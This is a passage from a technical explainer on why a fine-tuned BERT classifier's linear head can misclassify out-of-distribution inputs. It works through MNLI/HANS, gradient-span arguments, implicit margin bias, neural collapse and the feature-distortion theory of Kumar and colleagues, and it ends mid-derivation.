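# Why a fine-tuned classifier's decision boundary can fail to fit its encoder's representations outside the training dataset

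## Encoders, classification heads and the claim at issue

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or the name of an object for a photograph. The usual way to build a text classifier is to take a transformer, a type of neural network, that has already been trained on a large body of unlabelled text, add a small new layer that outputs labels, and train both on a labelled dataset. These classifiers tend to do well on further examples from the same source and often do worse on examples from elsewhere. One explanation is that the fault lies in the boundary that the new layer draws between the classes. Training fits this boundary to the transformer's outputs for the training examples, and its outputs for examples from elsewhere may lie in regions where the boundary was not fitted. This explanation is hard to test, partly because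 several different faults produce the same drop in accuracy.

### How a transformer becomes a classifier

Much of the work on this question uses BERT, a language model from Google that is far smaller than current ones. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on books and English Wikipedia, largely by hiding some of the word pieces in a passage and training the network to restore them. The smaller of their two versions has twelve layers and 110 million parameters. They put a special marker in front of every input, and the network's final vector at that position represents the whole input. This vector is the representation, $h$, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version. The encoder is the pretrained network that turns an input into $h$.

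The head is the new part. It consists of a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per class and a vector $b$ with one number per class (Devlin and colleagues leave $b$ out), and it computes the class scores

$$s = Wh + b.$$

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. With three classes, $W$ has 2,304 weights, while the encoder has 110 million.

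The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is therefore the set of representations at which the two highest scores are equal. For classes $j$ and $k$ that means

$$(w_j - w_k)\cdot h + (b_j - b_k) = 0,$$

where $w_j$ is the row of $W$ for class $j$. This equation describes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line in a plane. With three classes the boundary consists of pieces of three such surfaces. It is flat only in the space of representations. Among the inputs themselves the corresponding surface can be as contorted as the encoder makes it.

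A hyperplane also extends indefinitely, including through regions that contain no training examples. The classifier labels every point in those regions, and it can do so with high confidence because the gap between two classes' scores grows in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane where the scores are equal.

Two common ways to train such a classifier are linear probing and joint fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the model as $v^\top g_B(x)$, where $v$ is a linear head and $g_B$ is an encoder whose parameters $B$ equal $B_0$ after pretraining. Linear probing holds $B$ at $B_0$ and fits only $v$. Joint fine-tuning starts with $B$ at $B_0$ and usually a random $v$, then updates both $B$ and $v$ by gradient descent. Because updating $B$ changes the representations of the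 training examples, the final head fits representations that the pretrained encoder did not produce.

When they introduced BERT, Devlin and colleagues recommended fine-tuning the encoder and classification head together. They warned that BERT's summary vector means little as a sentence representation before fine-tuning, because pretraining used it only to judge whether one passage follows another. If a linear probe on that vector performs poorly, that is therefore weak evidence about what the rest of the encoder contains.

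### New domains, and inputs that belong to no class

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training dataset, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. In symbols, training examples are draws from a distribution $P_{\text{id}}$ over inputs and labels, and the two quantities of interest are the expected losses

$$L_{\text{id}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{id}}}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\text{ood}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{ood}}}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

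A test set that developers split off at random from their dataset estimates $L_{\text{id}}$. It gives no direct estimate of $L_{\text{ood}}$.

"A different source" can mean a new domain with the same classes or data with new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates shifts that preserve the labels, such as a move from photographs to cartoons, from shifts that bring in new classes, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. No head with two outputs can label the airplane correctly, so the sensible goal is to detect that the input is from a new class and decline to label it. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) draws the same distinction for text. Film reviews and book reviews express praise in much the same words, though the background vocabulary changes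 from "movie" to "book", whereas a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system fits none of the system's categories. Terminology varies, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses both "concept shift" and "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes. The concern here is a new domain with the same classes, where a correct answer exists and the classifier misses it. From here on, OOD refers to this kind of shift unless stated otherwise.

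### A running example: MNLI and HANS

In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if it rules the hypothesis out, and *neutral* otherwise. The standard training set is MNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Crowdworkers were shown a sentence from an existing text and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. The premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and travel guides. Only five of these appear in the training portion, so the evaluation data includes a modest change of domain.

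McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, made a harder test called HANS. They suspected that a classifier could do well on MNLI by answering entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This rule ignores word order. Given the premise "the doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "the lawyer visited the doctor", it answers entailment, even though the premise can be true while the hypothesis is false.

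HANS targets this word-overlap rule and two narrower forms of it. One applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, the other when it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is unclear whether *neutral* or *contradiction* fits better for pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer. A classifier trained on MNLI still chooses among three labels, and the scoring counts both *neutral* and *contradiction* as non-entailment.

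HANS is an imperfect example of a new domain. Its sentences are artificial, and its makers chose half of them because a tempting rule mislabels them. Arora and colleagues therefore treat it as challenge data, separate from ordinary background shift. A drop in accuracy on HANS may come from unfamiliar text, from reliance on the rule, or from both. Still, it is the best-studied case for the kind of model at issue, a BERT encoder and a linear head trained jointly on MNLI. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reported that such models can differ on HANS even when they are equally accurate on MNLI.

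### The explanation as a chain

Written out in steps, the explanation runs as follows.

1. The training loss depends on the head only through the scores it gives to representations of training examples. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the consequence as true by definition: an objective estimated on in-domain data leaves OOD performance underspecified.
2. In joint fine-tuning, head and encoder adapt to each other on those examples. The head comes to fit the representations as the encoder now produces them for training inputs.
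3. Inputs from a new domain get representations that lie elsewhere.
4. In that region the position of the boundary comes from something other than evidence about the new domain, such as the head's random starting weights, the settings of the training procedure, or the mere continuation of a surface fitted somewhere else.

Kumar and colleagues defend a more specific version of the claim, using a theory of two-layer linear networks and experiments on image models. In their account, fine-tuning changes the features of training inputs more than those of OOD inputs, and the head fits only the changed features of the training inputs.

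The third step is an empirical claim that may be false. An encoder fine-tuned on MNLI might put the doctor and lawyer pair in the middle of the region that MNLI's entailment pairs occupy, since many of those pairs also share most of their words. Plenty of training data would then constrain the boundary around that region, so the explanation would not apply even though the answer would still be wrong.

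A representation that lies outside the region covered by the training data also does not have to cause an error. In an idealised case that Arora and colleagues work through, the best linear classifier gives zero weight to background features, so changing only the background, by any amount, does not affect its predictions. The explanation therefore holds only if real heads fall short of that ideal and give some weight to directions that training had no reason to correct.

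### Four accounts, and what a new head would do

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether out-of-distribution failure comes from the wrong features or from good features with the wrong linear predictor, and remarked that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) still treats whether the encoder or the head is responsible as an open question for fine-tuned models. A natural test is to freeze the encoder and change only the head. The source head is the one obtained from the training dataset, and the target-fitted head is a new linear head fitted to labelled examples from the new domain. If accuracy returns with the target-fitted head, the encoder had kept the class in a form that a linear head can use.

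More than one explanation would still fit that result. On the free-head account, one head could work in both domains, but other heads fit the training data too. On the inconsistent-encoder account, a linear head can recover the class in each domain, but no single head does so in both.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this second situation can arise. Source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are numbers between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A single rule, label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, is correct for all of these inputs. An encoder then adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, so that both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1. Label 1 belongs to the upper half of this interval in the source domain and to the lower half in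 the target domain. A cut at 1/2 separates the classes perfectly in either domain, but the labels on its two sides are swapped between domains. Any head therefore classifies each point correctly in one domain and wrongly in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1.

A head fitted only to target-domain examples would succeed under both explanations, so its success cannot distinguish them. A head fitted to labelled examples from both domains together can, and Rosenfeld and colleagues used this kind of replacement head. The version that Kumar and colleagues defend fits neither explanation neatly, because they describe the features of ID and OOD examples after fine-tuning as "largely inconsistent", which, read strictly, places the fault in the encoder.

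On the shortcut account, the training data did determine the boundary, and that boundary relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training dataset but not in general. On the missing-information account, no linear head can recover the class from the new domain's representations, either because fine-tuning destroyed the information or because the encoder never represented it in a form a linear head could use. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case of an encoder that maps every input to the same point.

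| Account | Head fitted to the new domain | One head fitted to both domains | Head fitted again to the training dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free head | Accuracy returns | Good on both | New-domain accuracy can change with starting weights or settings |
| Inconsistent encoder | Accuracy returns | Poor on at least one | New-domain accuracy stays low |
| Shortcut | Accuracy returns as far as the encoder kept the class alongside the shortcut | Better on the new domain, perhaps at a cost on the old one | The same errors come back |
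| Missing information | Accuracy stays low | Poor on the new domain | Accuracy stays low |

These are pure cases, and a real classifier can suffer from several of the faults at once.

The free-head and shortcut accounts are the easiest to confuse because both attribute a bad boundary to the training data. The free-head account holds that the data left the boundary unconstrained, whereas the shortcut account holds that the data constrained it wrongly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction in general terms. In a structural failure, the training distribution favors the wrong predictor, as when a skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious spots. In an underspecified failure, the training distribution lacks the information to choose between good and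 bad predictors, and the training procedure returns one of them arbitrarily. Two identically trained models should share a structural defect, but they may behave differently if the failure is due to underspecification. More data of the same kind would only reinforce a structural failure.

MNLI shows how hard it can be to tell the shortcut account from the free-head account in practice. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, a ratio of about eight to one. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model could handle those with a separate rule about negation. These counts fit the shortcut account. But McCoy and colleagues also argue that BERT most likely had the information about subjects and objects that the doctor and lawyer example requires, and that MNLI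 failed to make clear how that information bears on inference, which gives some support to the free-head account. A wrong answer on HANS does not, by itself, favour either account.

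## What one training set fixes in the head and what it leaves free

The claim that training leaves parts of the boundary undetermined is easiest to check in linear probing, where each training example $i$ keeps the same representation $h_i$ throughout training. Joint fine-tuning is more complicated, but most of the mathematics can be understood from the head alone.

### The head's gradient

For one example with correct class $y$, putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

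$$\ell = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The derivative of this with respect to the score $s_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the correct class. Since $s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the derivative of $s_k$ with respect to the row $w_k$ is $h$. Summing over the training set gives the gradient of the total loss $L$:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, h_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the list of predicted probabilities for example $i$, and $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Each row of this matrix is a weighted sum of training representations. The weights are large for examples that the head gets wrong and close to zero for examples that it gets right with confidence.

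Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient at every step. After any number of steps, therefore,

$$w_k^{\text{final}} = w_k^{\text{start}} + \sum_i c_{ik} h_i$$

for some numbers $c_{ik}$. Now take a direction $u$ at right angles to every $h_i$. Because $u \cdot h_i = 0$ for all $i$, it follows that $u \cdot w_k^{\text{final}} = u \cdot w_k^{\text{start}}$, and the weight on $u$ stays where it began. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, note the same property for squared loss: every gradient, even one computed on a random batch, lies in the span of the training inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions outside the span a "frozen subspace".

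Suppose a two-class head has a single score $s$, the difference between its two class scores, and gives the first class the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. It has no bias term, and its weights after training are $(2, 0, w_3)$. The third coordinate is 0 in every training representation, so $w_3$ has kept its random starting value. An input from a new domain has the representation $(0.2, 0, 1.5)$, so its score is $0.4 + 1.5\,w_3$. If $w_3 = 0.4$, the score is 1.0 and the first class gets a probability of 0.73. If $w_3 = -0.4$, the score is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45, so the head predicts the second class. Heads with these two values of $w_3$ give identical outputs on all the training data. They also give identical outputs on a test set split off from the same source, as long as the third coordinate is 0 there too.

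### Weight decay and Adam

Weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Over enough steps, it would shrink $w_3$ to 0, giving the new input a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. That removes the effect of the random starting value, but if the third coordinate helps predict the class in the new domain, the head still does not use it. *Minnorm training* (2018) tested a training method that shrinks the frozen weights of deep linear networks. Test error no longer depended on the size of the starting weights and matched that of a linear model with its frozen weights removed by hand.

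Ordinary fine-tuning applies far less decay than that. A typical BERT run on MNLI makes three passes in batches of 32, about 36,800 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay coefficient of 0.01. Even if the learning rate never falls, decay shrinks a frozen weight by less than 2 percent in total, so in practice the weight stays about where it started.

The span argument also assumes plain gradient descent, but BERT models usually train with Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's recent size. This makes no difference in the example above, because a coordinate whose gradient is always zero gets no update from Adam either. But if all training representations are multiples of $(2, 1)$, every gradient also points along $(2, 1)$, while Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates and so points along $(1, 1)$. This step changes the weight on $(1,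 -2)$, a direction in which the training representations have no component. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (Vaswani, Babanezhad et al., 2020) confirms that Adam in its usual form leaves the span of the data, whereas a more computationally demanding version that rescales with a full matrix stays inside it.

Wilson and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the choice of optimizer matters a great deal. The first feature of each example equals its label, 1 or −1, and the next two are always 1. Each example also has features that no other example shares, one such feature if its label is 1 and five if it is −1. With squared loss and more features than examples, Adam converges to a head that puts equal weight on the first three features. A new example with label $y$ then gets a score proportional to $y + 2$, which is positive for both labels, so the head classifies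 every new example as positive. Gradient descent on the same data finds a head that classifies new examples without error, provided that positive examples are not too rare. Both heads fit the training set perfectly. The example is contrived and its test data come from the training distribution, but it shows that when several heads fit the training data, the optimizer can select one that generalizes badly.

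### When the training data fill the space

MNLI's 392,702 training pairs are enough for their representations to span all 768 dimensions, unless the encoder confines its outputs to a smaller subspace. If they span all 768, no direction is orthogonal to all of them, and the strict argument fails. It still has some force for small datasets. The representations of 500 labelled examples span at most 500 dimensions, so if the encoder is frozen, training leaves the head's weights unchanged in at least 268 dimensions.

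For large datasets the argument needs a weaker form, about directions in which the training representations vary very little. The gradient along a direction $u$ is $\sum_i (p_{ik} - y_{ik})(u \cdot h_i)$, which is small when all the $u \cdot h_i$ are small. Advani and Saxe work out the consequences exactly for a linear model with squared loss. Along each principal direction of the data, let $\lambda$ be the sum of the squared components of the training inputs. If the labels are free of noise, the error in that direction's weight shrinks in proportion to

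$$e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $t$ is training time in units that depend on the learning rate. At $t = 10$, a direction with $\lambda = 1$ has less than 0.005 percent of its initial error left. A direction with $\lambda = 0.001$ has 99 percent left, and it would need a training time of nearly 700 to lose half. The data do constrain its weight in principle, but training stops long before the constraint takes hold.

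Training for longer brings a different problem if the labels are noisy. Advani and Saxe's solution then contains a second term that grows towards the noise divided by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is about 32 times the noise for $\lambda = 0.001$. A weight on a low-variance direction therefore starts near its random initial value and may end up determined by label noise. Cross-entropy has no such simple solution, because the factors $p_i - y_i$ change during training, so these rates are only a guide to what a BERT head does.

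None of this hurts accuracy on data from the same source, because the components along these directions are small there too. It can hurt only if a new domain varies in directions where the training data did not. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, moved small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing in directions that lead away from the training data. This mostly changed the background pixels, because those directions are largely the ones of least variance. Digits written on patterned paper, for example, would vary in those pixels.

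### How much the random start can add

The code Google released with BERT draws the head's starting weights at random with a standard deviation of about 0.02. It also passes BERT's summary vector through a last layer that keeps each of the 768 coordinates between −1 and 1, so a representation's length is at most $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. The starting weights therefore add a random amount to each class score, with a standard deviation of at most $0.02 \times 27.7 \approx 0.55$. The bound for the gap between two class scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.78.

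Even that figure assumes a representation that lies wholly in directions training never touched. If only a tenth of its squared length lies there, the figure drops to 0.25. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.2, and a probability of 0.99 to a gap of 4.6. So leftover starting weights can change the predicted class of an input near the boundary, but they are too small to cause a confident error by themselves. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes, on theoretical grounds, that frozen directions add a negligible amount to the output if the initial weights are small.

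The worked example exaggerated the effect, because its values of 0.4 and −0.4 are twenty times the typical size of a BERT head's starting weights. With 0.02 and −0.02, the scores would be 0.43 and 0.37, and both heads would predict the same class.

This estimate also assumes that the representation has no particular tendency to align with the head's random initial weights. That is reasonable for a frozen encoder, which was trained without them. In joint fine-tuning, the encoder's updates depend on those weights, so they also affect the outcome indirectly, through the encoder. The calculation above does not limit this indirect effect.

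### Class regions with no outer edge

If the random start adds so little, the trained weights mostly determine where the boundary runs far from the training data. The hyperplanes they define extend indefinitely, and with only a few classes they cannot enclose a region. A class's region is the set of points where its score beats every other class's score, and each comparison cuts away one side of a hyperplane. Enclosing a region in 768 dimensions takes at least 769 such cuts. A three-class head makes only two per class, so each class's region extends to infinity. The softmax divides all its probability among the three classes, leaving none for the possibility that an input is far from anything seen in training.

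In *Distance Learner*, Chetan and Kwatra (2022) train a network to predict how far an input lies from the data of each class. The classifier can then decline to label an input that is far from every class. They tested the method only on synthetic data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a classifier built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with 0, can become arbitrarily confident far from its training data. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. When almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each class score is a straight-line function of $\alpha$. The score with the largest slope then exceeds the others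 by a growing margin, and the probability of its class tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same slopes in that region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Rescaling all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this. They contrast this with radial basis function networks, in which each training point's influence fades with distance, so that far from all the data every score approaches 0 and the class probabilities approach equality.

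Training a classifier to be unsure just outside its training data may not make it unsure farther away. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Vernekar and colleagues placed two classes at $(-10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ in a plane and trained a ReLU network to be unsure about points just outside them. It was still highly confident about many points farther away. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Adding an explicit third class for outside points worked much better.

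Even for ReLU networks, the theorem applies only when inputs can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values cannot, so it does not apply directly to images. It applies even less to transformers. BERT reads at most 512 word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is enormous but finite. Its layers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Multiplying the vector by ten before this operation leaves the result essentially the same, so the growing $\alpha$ in the proof cancels out.

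Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starts, bounded however far away the input is. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make this average grow without limit. In their small curve-fitting experiments, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, while networks with it levelled off. The result depends on how gradient descent behaves, because they also show that some weights fit the training data equally well but give unbounded outputs despite the normalisation. The theorem does not strictly cover a BERT classifier, which has finite width, starts from pretrained weights and trains on cross-entropy.

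Bounded scores don't prevent confident errors either. The difference between two rows of an untrained BERT head has a length of about 0.78. A representation of length 27.7 that pointed exactly along this difference would produce a score gap of nearly 22, and a gap of 4.6 is enough for a probability of 0.99. Layer normalisation rules out the extreme case in Hein and colleagues' theorem but still allows high confidence in the wrong class.

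### The pull towards large margins

So far the data have looked like the only thing that fixes the trained weights. Gradient descent has a preference of its own. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a hyperplane can separate without error. Cross-entropy never reaches zero on such data, since larger weights always lower it a little further, and so the weights keep growing. They proved that after $t$ steps the weights have the form

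$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution, the one whose boundary keeps the greatest possible distance from the nearest training points. A version for several classes with a softmax also holds. It covers the head of a frozen encoder directly, provided that the training representations are separable.

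The limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights. This is consistent with the span argument because the frozen weights stay in $\rho(t)$ at their original size while the rest outgrows them. In the worked example, if training continues until the first weight has doubled from 2 to 4, the new input's score is 1.4 with $w_3 = 0.4$ and 0.2 with $w_3 = -0.4$, so the two heads agree. But the weight grows in proportion to $\log t$, so doubling it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier from epoch 50 to epoch 4,000, the length of its last layer's weights went from 13.6 to 27.5. Training for three passes over MNLI stops well short of the limit.

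The preference matters for directions that the data do cover. If one class sits at $(1, 0.1)$ and the other at $(-1, -0.1)$, either coordinate alone separates them perfectly, so a head can fit the training data using only the first, only the second, or any mixture with positive weights. The max-margin head gives the first coordinate ten times the weight of the second, because the classes lie ten times farther apart along it. This preference does harm if the first coordinate is a shortcut. Gradient descent would arrive at this head from any random start. Agreement between repeated runs therefore doesn't prove that the data determined the boundary, since the agreement may come from the training algorithm.

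The optimizer also affects which large-margin solution training tends toward. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million epochs on a small dataset, and the weights did not end up in the max-margin direction. Vaswani and colleagues prove that every hyperplane through the origin that separates the data is the max-margin solution for some way of measuring length. "Large margin" is therefore a vague description unless the measure of length is specified. Plain gradient descent uses ordinary Euclidean length, but there is no equally simple answer for Adam. For a typical BERT head, the theorem is best read as describing a tendency.

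### Neural collapse

All of this depends on how much of the space the training representations occupy, and one finding suggests that they may occupy almost none of it. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported that when developers keep training a whole network, encoder included, after it has stopped making errors on its training set, the representations of each class gather around their mean. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists three accompanying changes: the class means move to equal distances and equal angles from one another, the rows of the head line up with the class means, and the head comes to assign each representation to the class with the nearest mean.

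If collapse were complete, the strict span argument would hold for a dataset of any size. The encoder would map all the training examples in three classes to just three points. These span at most 3 of the 768 dimensions, so further training of the head by gradient descent could not change its weights in the other 765.

However, *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) observes that practical networks typically do not reach complete collapse, for instance because the last layers cannot freely rearrange the output of earlier layers. Even when the training examples collapse, new examples from the same source may not. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found this in an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

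*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the spread of representations within each class as BERT models trained on MNLI and on a dataset of online comments. It reports no strong evidence of collapse on either dataset within the usual number of training steps. The spread on held-out examples was within a factor of ten of the spread on training examples. A BERT classifier trained in the usual way on MNLI therefore does not have 765 empty directions. Any freedom its head has must lie in directions where the training representations vary a little. How much that freedom matters depends on how far a new domain's inputs extend along those directions.

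## How training head and encoder together changes some representations and not others

Joint fine-tuning changes the representations as well as the boundary. Kumar and colleagues argue that the boundary's poor fit outside the training data starts with feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the representation along some input directions but not others. They prove that this mechanism exists but establish little about the size of its effect, and their experiments support some steps of the argument better than others.

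### A linear encoder and a linear head

In the model, an input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, the encoder is a matrix $B$ with $k$ rows, and the head is a list $v$ of $k$ weights. The representation is $Bx$ and the output is the number $v^\top Bx$. The task is regression with squared error, so there are no classes yet. Kumar and colleagues assume that one pair, $v_\star$ and $B_\star$, gives the right output for every input in both domains, and they write $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ for the combined weights. Pretraining has produced an encoder $B_0$ close to $B_\star$.

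With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in $Y$, the loss is $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so gradient updates don't change $Bu$, which keeps its pretrained value $B_0u$ throughout training. Such directions exist whenever the training inputs span fewer than $d$ dimensions. Kumar and colleagues suggest 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and a training span of about 5,000 dimensions as typical sizes. Some of the head's weights stay fixed for the same reason, as shown earlier, except that the directions in that case are in representation space rather than input space.

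The head's gradient is $2BX^\top(XB^\top v - Y)$, which contains the same errors on the training inputs. If the steps are infinitely small, an idealisation known as gradient flow, then $vv^\top$ and $BB^\top$ change at the same rate, and the difference

$$vv^\top - BB^\top$$

stays constant from beginning to end. The head therefore cannot change its size along any direction of the representation without a matching change in the encoder. A head that starts far from a good solution has a long way to go, and it drags the encoder along.

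### One training input, four starting heads

An example with two input dimensions and one feature shows the consequences. Let the true weights be $(1, 1)$ and the pretrained encoder be perfect, with $B_0 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, or about $(0.71, 0.71)$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with label 1. The new domain contains the input $(0, 1)$, whose correct output is also 1.

A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged and solves $0.71\,v = 1$. This gives $v = 1.41$ and the correct output of 1 on $(0, 1)$.

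In joint training, the second encoder weight $b_2$ stays at 0.71 because the training input's second coordinate is zero. The first weight $b_1$ and the head $v$ both change until $v b_1 = 1$, while $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value, which is −0.5 when $v$ starts at 0. These two equations give $b_1 = 1.13$ and $v = 0.88$. The output on $(0, 1)$ is then $0.88 \times 0.71 = 0.62$.

| Starting head | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Output on $(1,0)$ | Output on $(0,1)$ |
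|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (from the probe) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.80 |
| −1 | −1.13 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.80 |

All four models fit the training input exactly. The last one is the worst because $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at 0.5, so $v$ can never pass through zero. The head stays negative, and training compensates by reversing the sign of the encoder's first weight but never makes the same correction to the second.

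Fitting a new head cannot fix the model, because no single $v$ now gives the correct output, 1, for both inputs. After training from $v = 0$, the encoder maps $(1, 0)$ to 1.13 and $(0, 1)$ to 0.71, which require heads of 0.88 and 1.41 respectively. After training from $v = -1$, the two representations have opposite signs, so a head fitted to $(0, 1)$ alone would fail on $(1, 0)$. This is the inconsistent-encoder account, and it holds more generally in the linear model. Suppose the pretrained features are perfect and the untouched directions involve all $k$ of them. Those directions then require exactly the head $v_\star$, but $v_\star$ gives the right outputs on the training inputs only if fine-tuning has left $v_\star^\top B$ unchanged on those inputs, which it generally has not.

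These are regression errors, and some of them do not change the predicted class. If the class is the sign of the output, the models whose heads started at 0 and 1 both classify $(0, 1)$ correctly. Both misclassify $(-1, 1.2)$, which is nearer the true boundary. Its true output is 0.2, but they give −0.25 and −0.04. Rescaling $v$ cannot correct this because it does not move the line where the output changes sign.

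### The lower bound on the error

Kumar and colleagues generalise the example to a bound that holds at every moment of joint training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

The factor in front depends on the new domain's inputs. $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over these inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much they vary in the direction where they vary least. The factor is zero if the inputs do not vary at all in some direction, but the argument still works as long as they extend into enough directions outside the training span.

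The cosine measures how far $R_0$, the set of input directions that the encoder $B_0$ responds to, lies outside the span of the training inputs. Each unit vector in $R_0$ has a component in $S^\perp$, the set of directions at right angles to all the training inputs, and the cosine is the length of the shortest such component. It is 0.71 in the example, and it would be zero if $R_0$ contained any direction within the training span.

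Head alignment error is the name for $\varphi$, defined by

$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|.$$

The head-error term compares the starting head $v_0$ with the correct one, $v_\star$. It equals $\|v_\star\|^2$ for a head that starts at zero. It also tends to be large for random starting heads of any scale, because a random direction is unlikely to match $v_\star$. The term $\epsilon$ is the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$ after the best possible rotation. Kumar and colleagues subtract $\epsilon$, even though worse features ought to raise the error, because an error in the pretrained features and an error from fine-tuning could cancel. They consider this very unlikely.

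The proof assumes that the fine-tuned model has a small error on all inputs and derives a condition that random heads rarely meet. On inputs in $S^\perp$ the encoder has not moved, so it still agrees closely with $B_\star$, and the outputs can be right there only if the trained head is close to $v_\star$. Small error on all inputs then means that $B^\top v_\star$ is close to $w_\star$, as it was before training. Multiplying the conserved matrix by $v_\star$ on both sides gives

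$$(v^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B^\top v_\star\|^2 = (v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B_0^\top v_\star\|^2.$$

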